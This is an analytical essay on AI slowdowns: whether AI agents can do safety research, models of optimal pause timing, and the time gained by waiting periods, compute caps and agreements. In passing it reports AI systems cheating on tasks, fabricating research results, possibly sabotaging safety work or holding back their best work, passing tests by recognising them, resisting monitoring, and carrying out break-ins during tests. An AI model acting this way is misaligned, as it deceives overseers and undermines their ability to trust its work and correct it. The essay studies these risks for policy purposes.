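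AI systems working as safety researchers may also have the faults they are supposed to study. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety document for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model had sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. METR's estimates of the length of task the model could complete ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, monitors caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from those attempts. This is somewhat reassuring, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A model with aims of its own might sabotage safety research or hold back its best work.

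Companies could have people check everything important, but human review, like serial work, would then limit the speed of the research, however many copies of an AI system a company ran. Capability researchers who move to safety during a slowdown might therefore be most useful as reviewers.

### Are the checks good enough?

Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, because some safety research is much easier to check than the rest. He distinguishes three kinds: work that aims to improve a number, ordinary science that tests hypotheses by experiment, and conceptual work that people can judge only by thinking about it. Much alignment research is ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. If AI can safely do much of this science, it can help people find better ways to check the conceptual work.

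He also points out that the same difficulty will slow AI down in other fields. Companies want trustworthy AI research in medicine and engineering too, so they have a strong commercial reason to solve the problem. But they might solve it too late to help with safety research, where a mistake could do much more harm than in those fields.

Checking the agents' work is sometimes quick as well. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing their own. They expect checking to become harder if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then produce ideas that people cannot follow.

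The hopeful case for AI systems as safety researchers is convincing for experiments but less so for the final decision that a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains errors too, and that most sciences correct their errors over time. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and nobody died from that mistake, but a company that wrongly trusts a dangerous model may not have decades to discover its error.

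AI systems working as safety researchers are more useful for finding faults than for showing that there are none. If an untrustworthy agent finds a way to make a model lie, people can check the result by repeating the experiment, but if it reports finding nothing, they have to trust that it looked properly. Even fairly unreliable AI systems could therefore find evidence that a slowdown needs to last longer, though they could do much less to show that it can safely end.

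### Better researchers, more dangerous researchers

A slowdown would get more safety research out of AI systems if it came when they were more capable, but they would also be more dangerous to use. Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of safety research at the level of the best human experts. Somebody will therefore probably have AI systems that can do such research for a while before losing control of them. Nobody knows how long that period would last, or whether people would recognise it at the time.

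The same models could also speed up capability research. A pause that stopped companies from running their best models would lose most of the extra labour. If the pause allowed them to run the models for safety work, inspectors would have to check that the models were not also designing a successor. The models would also be more worth stealing, because a stolen copy could give a less careful rival the same extra labour.

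One compromise is to have a weaker model, which people understand better, work on a stronger one, as Claude Sonnet 5 did. The gap in that experiment was tiny, with the models scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch's index of capabilities. Developers could repeat the process, with each generation helping to check the next, but an early mistake could carry through to later generations. If each check had an independent 5 per cent chance of missing something disastrous, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations.

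Small steps would also take time. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults in more capable models may appear only during work that lasts for days. An agent that makes one attempt at a time can make more than 1,400 in a month if each takes half an hour, but only ten if each takes three days.

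## Is a month of delay worth more late than early?

A slowdown that begins shortly before the most dangerous systems arrive gives researchers better models to study and use. It also leaves less room for error, because those systems may arrive before the slowdown starts. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is probably the most detailed attempt to calculate when to pause and for how long. Bostrom favours moving fast towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

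### The price of waiting

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-aligned superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing. He assumes it would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people now alive about 1,400 more years on average, compared with about 40 without it. Someone who cared only about living longer would then prefer launching it now to never launching it, unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

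The choice isn't really between now and never, since researchers can lower the risk while everyone waits. Bostrom's simplest model of waiting counts only people alive today and gives the risk of catastrophe from a launch after t years as:

risk at launch = p0 × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

The risk today is p0, and g is the fraction of the remaining risk that research removes each year. The delay that gives people the longest expected life is:

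t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and m1 is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, any delay shortens people's expected lives.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. In a year of waiting, 2.5 per cent of people die, half of whom would have survived a launch. Waiting a year therefore lowers people's average chance of a very long life by about 1.2 percentage points, after a small allowance for the extra year they live before the launch. If research removes 1 per cent of the risk each year, it raises that chance by only half a point, so waiting is not worthwhile. If it removes 5 per cent, the gain is about 2.5 points in the first year. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, while the loss grows because more of the people who die would have survived the launch. The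 two are equal after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32 per cent.

The best delay is zero if research removes less than about 2.3 per cent of the risk a year, and it peaks at about 9.6 years if research removes 7.5 per cent a year. Faster progress than that shortens the best delay, because there is soon very little risk left to remove. The best delay is 3.9 years if research halves the risk every year, and 1.7 years if research removes 90 per cent a year.

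The hump offers some support for a short, intense slowdown. If a crash programme raised the yearly fall in risk from 5 per cent to 50, the best delay would be 3.9 years instead of 8.8, and the risk at launch would be about 3 per cent instead of 32. But research would have to move 13.5 times as fast, which is slightly more than the highest guess for any past crash programme.

Bostrom's refinements often change the length of the delay by only a few years. When a 50 per cent risk falls by a tenth each year, the simple formula gives a delay of 9.4 years. Valuing each future year 3 per cent less than the one before raises it to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 if extra years also matter less to people who already have many.

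The best delay varies more from person to person. With the same risk and rate of progress, the formula gives about four months for someone who expects to live ten more years and nearly thirteen years for someone who expects sixty. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

### Whose deaths count?

Bostrom's death rate is too high for short delays. He gets 2.5 per cent a year by assuming that people of every age are equally likely to die. Carlsmith uses 0.75 per cent and suspects that Bostrom's figure is far off, which seems right, because 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of 8 billion people. Most people die old, so a population with an average of 40 years left loses few people in the next five years. Over several decades, though, 0.75 per cent is too low, because the people now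 alive would get older.

The answer changes even more if we count future generations, who will exist only if humanity survives. Carlsmith thinks leaving them out is a glaring moral omission. Bostrom cites a simpler model, published by Binder in 2021, that weighs the danger of launching AI against the danger that something else destroys humanity first. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of research would raise the chance of a good outcome by the same proportion as the other dangers would lower it. Carlsmith puts the risk from those other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, at about 0.1 per cent a year.

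The table gives the best delay for a risk that starts at 50 per cent:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Existing people, 2.5 per cent die each year | Existing people, 0.75 per cent die each year | Survival of humanity, 0.1 per cent yearly danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 50 per cent | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 per cent | 9.4 years | 20 years | 38 years |
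| 5 per cent | 8.8 years | 29 years | 64 years |
| 1 per cent | None | 26 years | 170 years |

The moral disagreement matters a great deal when safety research is slow, but hardly at all when it is very fast, because the best delay is then roughly two to three years in all three calculations. People who believe a year or two of intense work can remove most of the risk can therefore agree on a slowdown without first agreeing about future generations.

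Carlsmith's threshold of 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, which is based on these two background rates, also limits how long a delay is worthwhile. He criticises advocates who would hold AI back over a risk of 1 per cent or less, or until there is something like a formal proof of safety. If the risk is 1 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, another year of delay reduces it by only 0.1 percentage points, about what humanity would lose by waiting.

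In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to the whole approach. He argues that the calculations treat people as if they wanted only long and pleasant lives, when many also care about those who come after them. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never discusses consent. His greatest fear is that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper literally.

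The objection about preferences seems strong. Bostrom notes that the risk in the model can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, the simplest version favours a launch that hardly anyone would agree to, in which 96 per cent of people die and the rest get 1,400 years of life each.

Bostrom answered similar criticism in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He also pointed out that governments spend much less on preventing climate change and managing nuclear waste than on their current populations. The paper states that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way of avoiding responsibility for an argument that he thinks will encourage haste.

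### The safety windfall

In the models so far, research removes the same fraction of the risk every year, so a month of it achieves as much early as late. Bostrom drops this assumption in a more elaborate model, which divides development into phases. Phase 1 is the time before AGI exists, when researchers have only weaker systems to learn from. Phase 2 begins when developers have AGI but have not yet put it into wide use. Researchers can then examine the actual system, change it, test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by slower progress as the easier problems run out.

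Some invented figures illustrate how large a windfall could be. Suppose that for 0.3 years after AGI arrives, research removes risk at a rate of 90 per cent a year. The risk would halve in less than four months. At an ordinary rate of 5 per cent a year, the same reduction would take about 13 years.

Bostrom's own figures are a little more modest. He divides Phase 2 into four stages and uses the rates below in several of his scenarios. The last two columns assume that an ordinary year removes 5 per cent of the risk and that the risk is 20 per cent when AGI arrives.

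| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Ordinary work matched by one month | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3.6 months | 70 per cent | 23 months | 13.9 per cent |
| 2b | 1 year | 25 per cent | 5.6 months | 10.5 per cent |
| 2c | 5 years | 5 per cent | 1 month | 8.1 per cent |
| 2d | No end | 2 per cent | 12 days | Falls slowly |

On these figures, a month of delay just after AGI arrives is worth nearly two years of ordinary work, while a month of delay seven years later is worth less than two weeks of it. The first two stages last about 16 months and produce as much safety progress as 12.7 years of ordinary work. If ordinary research removed only 2 per cent of the risk a year, those stages would be equivalent to 32 years of it, though the system would be no safer at the end.

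All of these rates are unmeasured assumptions, and the lengths of the recommended pauses depend directly on them. Bostrom lists the best pause for 56 combinations of starting risk and rates of progress. In 32 of them, the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed stages does, usually after 3.6 months or 1.3 years. In another 12, there is no pause. His finding that the best pause often lasts months or a small number of years therefore largely reflects the lengths he chose for the windfall.

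Averaged over the 16 months, the assumed windfall requires research to go about ten times as fast as usual, which is within the range for past crash programmes but close to the top. The first 3.6 months are harder to believe, since research would have to go 23 times as fast as usual and many experiments take longer than that to finish. Anthropic's month-long repair of its training environments in 2026 is an example of the quick gains Bostrom has in mind. But OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. If more capable systems are better at hiding their faults, having the real system to study may help less than he expects.

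Bostrom also considers what happens if developers can speed up Phase 1. Suppose AGI is five years away, ordinary research removes 5 per cent of the risk a year, and the risk today is 20 or 50 per cent. On his figures, the best plan is then to build AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years. Compared with an equally long pause after the ordinary five-year wait, existing people get the launch five years sooner and lose only the slow safety progress of Phase 1. If today's risk is 80 per cent, there is no benefit to speeding up Phase 1.

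He then adds tests to the model. Researchers run a new test each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk. The best launch date then depends on the test results instead of being fixed in advance. In one scenario the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. In another they shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, because systems that keep passing go into use sooner.

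A rule like this is clearly better than a fixed date if the tests are accurate. In Bostrom's model, a dangerous system cannot recognise a test and behave well to pass it, but AI systems in 2026 may have done so. A developer who applied the rule to a dangerous system with this ability would launch it early because it was good at passing tests. Bostrom adds that even with sound tests, decision-makers have to be willing to act on a bad result.

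### What early work does for a late pause

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work are more valuable early and which late. He argued that research on a specific danger is usually more valuable late, because people working far in advance cannot tell which dangers will matter, which methods will apply or which problems others will solve anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness, and thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades ahead has less than a tenth of the value it would have later. Amodei made much the same point with his remark about studying bacteria to learn human psychology.

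Other work gains from an early start. Researchers waste less effort if they find out sooner that their field is heading in the wrong direction. Training is useful for longer when people receive it at the start of their careers. Recruits can bring in more recruits, so an early hour spent building the field could well yield a hundred hours of work later. Ord thought labour spent on growth or on choosing a direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much early on.

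Another reason to start early is that some work has to be done in sequence, though Ord was least certain of this reason. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and starting too soon might mean working on the wrong problem.

Much of the early work Ord describes makes later research more productive, which weakens Bostrom's case for rushing through Phase 1. Bostrom treats the windfall as the same size whether researchers have had twenty years to prepare or none. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and AGI is five years away. If researchers use those years at the ordinary rate and then pause for 1.3 years, the risk falls to 20 per cent. If developers skip the five years and the windfall is unaffected, the risk at launch is 26 per cent. If the lack of preparation halves the rate of progress during the pause, the risk is 36 per cent. Six extra points of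 risk might be acceptable in exchange for launching five years sooner, at least to people who count only those now alive, but sixteen would be much harder to justify.

An extra year before AGI may also be worth more than an extra year at the end of a long late pause, although the first months after AGI arrives are still the most valuable. If the safety field kept up its recent growth during the extra early year, it would have a quarter more people ready when AGI arrived, and with λ at 0.75 research would go about 18 per cent faster. Over the 16 months of Bostrom's windfall, that would add 2.3 ordinary years of progress, on top of the ordinary year of research done before AGI. Extending the late pause by a year after the windfall ends, from 1.3 years to 2.3, would add only one ordinary year.

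Ord was writing about when to do safety work, not when to slow AI down, and people can recruit and train researchers without a slowdown. Some concrete research also has to happen early. A reader of the Global Priorities Project version of Ord's essay replied that you attract researchers by doing interesting research, because talk about doing research attracts people who like to talk. People also learn things by trying them that they can't learn by planning. Ord had already accepted that some early research is useful for these reasons.

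His advice suited a time when the danger seemed distant. In the survey he cited, the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. By the autumn of 2026, Amodei was talking about serious damage within 6 to 12 months. Nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to put off research when the relevant systems are only a generation or two away.

### When a late pause comes too late

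In Bostrom's model, developers can study a system for as long as they like without risk before they launch it. That is hard to accept after the break-ins that AI models carried out during tests in 2026. A more capable system might escape or be stolen during the months researchers spend trying to make it safe.

A moderate risk of catastrophe from studying the system would remove much of the case for a longer pause, but not the case for a short one. For a system with a 20 per cent risk, using Bostrom's rates of progress and the death rates from his simple model, Stage 2a would be worth completing even if studying the system carried a 15 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, while Stage 2b would not be worth starting if that chance were above about 2 per cent. Better containment therefore makes a longer pause worthwhile, and developers have to build it before the system exists.

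People also have to recognise the right moment. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that there may be no single launch, only a gradual series of advances and deployments. Each new model might then bring a small windfall of safety progress, and several short pauses would capture more of it than one long one. But each pause would require somebody to stop work while the latest model still looked manageable. A company with close rivals may not have even the 3.6 months that the most productive stage takes. Bostrom put the leader's advantage at a few months and said it was unclear who was ahead.

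A late start does the most harm to laws and inspections because they take a long time to put in place. California took about nine months to pass SB 53, and an agreement between countries would probably take longer. A pause of a few months just before launch gives researchers the best system to work on, but it is almost useless to a legislature that has not already started work on a bill.

Other dangers may also grow as AI improves, which would make a month of waiting riskier later. Carlsmith gives the example of AI helping more people to make biological weapons before defences catch up, and considers this a reason for any pause to come earlier. Bostrom expects a similar increase in danger around the arrival of AGI and considers it a reason to keep the late pause short. These two conclusions are compatible. But if less advanced AI made the world safer in the meantime, for example by improving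 defences against pandemics, a late delay would carry less risk.

An early pause is more certain because the systems are still under control, but a late one may be worth the risk. At Bostrom's rates, a 1.3-year pause after AGI arrives yields as much safety progress as 12.7 ordinary years, compared with 1.3 for the same pause early. By this measure, waiting for the late pause is better if it has more than about a one-in-ten chance of happening. If the late pause were worth only a quarter as much, the chance would have to be above four in ten. Early preparation, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", can raise those odds without using up any of the delay. It gives developers and governments the ability to slow down if the evidence of danger gets stronger.

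## How much time would proposed slowdowns gain?

The time a slowdown gains is how long it delays the arrival of a dangerous system. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A 14-day rule for every new model would gain several times as much.

Lifland's estimates come from the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of AI progress. Its standard version measures capability by "effective compute":

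effective compute = C × S

C is all the computing power spent on training so far, and S is software efficiency, or how much capability each unit of computing power yields. Software improves through research, which takes people, AI systems and, above all, computing power for experiments. Improvements get harder to find as software advances, as in Jones's formula for productivity. Better AI also speeds up this research, which improves AI further.

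### Why six weeks may gain three days

Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research. Its staff and AI systems could still test new algorithms and improve existing models with reinforcement learning. Delaying one large run by six weeks hardly changes C, which has built up over years, and S keeps growing in the meantime. The run will also use better methods in January than it could have in November, which makes up for some of the lost time.

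Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. One possible reason is that multiplying C by S applies every new algorithm to all past training, but a company has to train again to benefit from one, so losing a training run sets it back more than the formula implies. But even if the true delay were three times as long as the model estimates, the six weeks would gain little more than a week.

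The postponement may still be worthwhile, because security and alignment work can lower the risk without moving the date at all.

### Waiting periods

Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable new model to improve future models. A regulator could later lengthen the wait. He hopes to prevent AI systems from building generation after generation of successors without people intervening or understanding what happens. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait that exempts alignment, security and safety work.

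People and older models can continue research during the wait, so little progress is lost as long as people do much of the work and the older model is nearly as good as the new one. More is lost once AI does most of the research, and the wait recurs with each new model.

Lifland's median estimates fit this pattern. A 60–90 day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Very roughly, each day of waiting delays full automation of AI research by one day and automation of nearly all white-collar work by almost two days.

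These are central estimates from wide distributions, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. The 60–90 day figures also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could escape it by improving its models in many small steps.

Others suggest longer waits. Westover proposes six months as a stopgap, and *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests perhaps nine. If the time gained grew in proportion to the wait, six months would gain about five or six months before full automation of AI research and ten to twelve months before automation of white-collar work, though this extrapolates far beyond the original estimates.

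### Caps on computing power

Most of the companies' research depends on chips, so limiting chips slows all of it at once. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping capability research at 15 per cent of a company's computing power, compared with 64 per cent in their example of a company without a cap. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. They published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

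A cap gains more than a single halt because it slows research every day it is in force. If it makes progress N times as slow, during a stretch that would otherwise take T months, the delay is:

delay = (N − 1) × T

A revised version of the AI Futures Project's model gives a way to estimate N. If research computing falls by a factor of c, then:

N = c^((r + β)/(1 + β))

Here r is how strongly research effort responds to computing power, and β is how quickly software improvements get harder to find. With fewer chips, a company needs better software to reach the same capability. If better software is very hard to find, a tenfold cut in chips slows progress almost tenfold. The median estimate is that a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of about six, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8.

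Going from 64 per cent to 15 per cent is roughly a fourfold cut, which on the median figures slows progress to about a third of its speed. Six months of progress would then take eighteen months, which matches the estimate that the cap would gain a year. But if the intelligence explosion would otherwise have taken only two months, the same cap would gain about four months. The cap therefore gains the least time when progress would have been fastest, which is also when people would most want more time.

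*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets a similarly strong result from a simpler model, in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. The model assumes better software cannot set off runaway progress without more chips. If that assumption is wrong, limits on chips will gain less time.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all such limits, including waiting periods, would require someone to check how companies use their chips, because a company could otherwise obey the rule on the chips that auditors can see and break it on others. Companies might also relabel capability research as safety research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues would make that harder by requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work,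 with few exceptions. Under their proposal, 70 per cent of computing power would go to serving customers, 25 per cent to this open safety research and 5 per cent to everything else.

### Rules that depend on a safety case

A safety-case rule requires a company to convince auditors that a model is safe, so the delay it causes has no fixed length. The rule gains no time if the auditors approve the model at once, but it could stop development for years if no company can convince them.

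Westover expects approval to be easy to get, and compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Even a perfect test of whether a model is safe to deploy would leave other dangers, since a thief could steal the research behind a model the company never released. A company might also run fewer of the tests in which its models could misbehave. Westover would rather slow down now and use the time to develop better ways to assess risk.

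Lifland, Halstead and colleagues nevertheless think the best eventual system would be a limit on risk. Their example is a rule requiring companies to keep existential risk below 1 per cent a month. That would allow about 11 per cent over a year, which shows how low a monthly limit has to be. The tests available in 2026 probably could not distinguish a monthly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent.

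### Ten years by agreement

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. This delay is a goal rather than an estimate like Lifland's medians. It depends on a joint system of AI regulation with China, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the linchpin of the plan. Companies in several countries would keep improving their models, but slowly. Kokotajlo told Axios that the companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

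*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter slowdown, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances by restricting large training runs and some research. People would keep access to existing AI applications.

If a ten-year agreement has a 10% chance of happening, it gains one year on average, about the same as the cap. The two measures can also reinforce each other. Lifland would pause AI research at once, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

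### What a delay means in capability

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a delay of d months divides the task length AI can complete on a given date by 2^(d/3.6). With a two-month delay, for example, AI could complete only 68-hour tasks on the day it would otherwise have reached 100-hour tasks.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Growth in task length over that time |
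|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | 2–3 days | 1–2 per cent |
| 14-day wait, to full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | 9 per cent |
| 14-day wait, to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 19 per cent |
| 60–90 day wait, to full automation of AI research | 2 months | 47 per cent |
| 60–90 day wait, to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | 2-fold to 2.6-fold |
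| 15 per cent cap on capability research | 1 year | 10-fold |

The trend may not hold. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase (discussed in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If progress keeps speeding up, a month gained in late 2027 would hold back more capability than a month gained in 2026.

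*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. In data from inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If task length doubles every 7.2 months, a year's delay would postpone about a threefold increase instead of a tenfold one.

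### How long is the lead?

A company that slows down alone gains at most the time its nearest rival needs to catch up. If that rival is two months behind and keeps going, a year's pause delays the dangerous system by only two months, and the rival builds it instead. 80,000 Hours says this is why none of the companies "wants to slow down first". American rules would solve this problem among American companies, but Chinese companies could continue development.

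Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six or seven months by public release dates, and perhaps two months more because American companies hold back their best models for longer. Chinese developers train on the output of American models, buy the same training data later at a lower price and learn which ideas have worked. Without American models and methods to copy, China would be 13 or 14 months behind. An American slowdown would give Chinese developers less to copy, so they would also slow down, though probably by less.

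Delaying only the public release of new models might not shrink the lead over Chinese developers, since they would get those models later too. But it would gain no time to deal with a model that is dangerous even when used only inside the company, because the company would keep developing more capable models.

The American advantage in chips leaves more room for a slowdown. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as many chips as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as many as its Chinese counterpart. The company's advantage might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which implies a λ of about 0.5. If both companies started by giving the same share of their chips to capability research, the 15 per cent cap would leave the American company with about four fifths as many research chips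 as its rival, and its research would be about 10 per cent slower. On these figures its lead would shrink slowly, but it would shrink faster in practice because followers can copy leaders' earlier discoveries.

Parrack also thinks a steadier pace might not slow development much, since OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Slowing down would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, which could eliminate the lead overnight.

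Politicians may not want to give up any of the US lead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts". Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that the fear of China has little to do with measured gaps, so a bigger lead would not ease it. If Qian is right, racing ahead now to slow down safely later is a poor plan, because politicians may never feel far enough ahead to slow down.

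### Algorithms keep improving

A limit on large training runs would leave much of what now improves AI unrestricted. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, a common threshold in AI rules. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower.

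In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests basing a limit on perplexity instead. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains that companies would agree not to go below a set score until they had better ways to monitor their models, such as a successor to reading the models' written reasoning. Unlike a limit on operations, this would cover gains from better pretraining algorithms as well as from bigger runs.

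A limit on the pretraining score would not catch gains from reinforcement learning, because the score does not depend on that later stage of training, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports some of the figures in the essay. GPT-4.5 scored 0.876 on OpenAI's log scale and o3 scored 0.902, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Yet o3 was much more capable, scoring 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, outside auditors and a delay before companies use a new model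 internally.

Better algorithms are a particular problem for a long agreement because they let small projects do what once took large ones. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^23 after five years, and inspectors would have to find much smaller groups of chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that Plan A would make this problem worse because it would publish algorithms on the assumption that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to use them.

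One reply in the same discussion is that Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, and the most dangerous ones may have cost more. That is a fair point for now, but the same improvements would also lower the cost of those models. An agreement that slows algorithm research would slow this decline, but secret projects would probably still limit how long Plan A could last.

### Does a pause end in a jump?

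An overhang could cancel most of the time that a pause gains. Suppose chips and algorithms each improve threefold a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Companies train no larger models for a year, but they keep buying chips and improving algorithms. When the pause ends, they can train a model with nine times the effective compute, and they are back on the old schedule once that model is finished. The pause has gained a few months at most. If algorithm research had stopped as well, only the threefold growth in chips would have built up, and the pause would have gained about half a year.

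A sudden catch-up could be more dangerous than steady progress, because researchers would have no intermediate models to learn from. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* adds that if superintelligence is close, pausing software improvements could greatly raise the maximum speed of a later takeoff. Companies would have more chips by then, so they could run more AI systems as researchers from the first day. Leicht considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume it from a worse position.

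Defenders of a pause can reply that catching up with the old schedule afterward is no worse than never having paused, provided the safety work done during the pause was useful. Companies also buy chips because they expect to sell better models, so a long pause would probably reduce their purchases. These replies are reasonable, but they don't address the loss of intermediate models.

A better-designed slowdown answers more of the objection. A regulator could lift a cap in steps, so that the chips serving customers under Larsen and Dean's plan don't all return to capability research at once. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal to stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, envision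 a pause of perhaps ten years. Chips built during the pause would add little to the overhang, but companies would still own their older chips, and better algorithms could accumulate unless research slowed too.

### What if it never ends?

Some people fear that a temporary pause will become permanent. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, and nobody may ever be able to prove that it can. Chip factories that had stopped making training chips would presumably need years to restart. Westover lists pausing for too long among the dangers of safety-case rules, since it could delay AI's benefits or let an adversary build powerful AI first.

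Temporary bans sometimes last for decades. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and planned to review the decision by 1990. The ban has never been lifted, but Norway and Iceland objected to it and went on whaling, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same. A permanent AI pause with similar exceptions would give up many of AI's benefits and still leave some of the danger.

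But commercial whaling was a declining industry by the 1980s, and AI companies would press much harder to resume development. The halts in genetics, spaceflight and aviation all ended, and the AI halts of 2026 lasted weeks. So an AI pause seems more likely to end too soon than to become permanent.

Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters to people who expect large benefits from AI. Suppose a pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10. Someone who thought that never building advanced AI would be as bad as a catastrophe should still accept the pause if its chance of becoming permanent were below 11 per cent. If the pause cut the risk only to 18 per cent, the limit would be about 2 per cent. But treating the two outcomes as equally bad is too harsh on a permanent pause, because a later generation could still end it, while nobody could reverse an extinction.

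Legislators could have a pause expire each year unless they voted to renew it. That would make the pause less likely to become permanent, but developers who expected the next vote to fail would have good reason to stockpile chips and wait.
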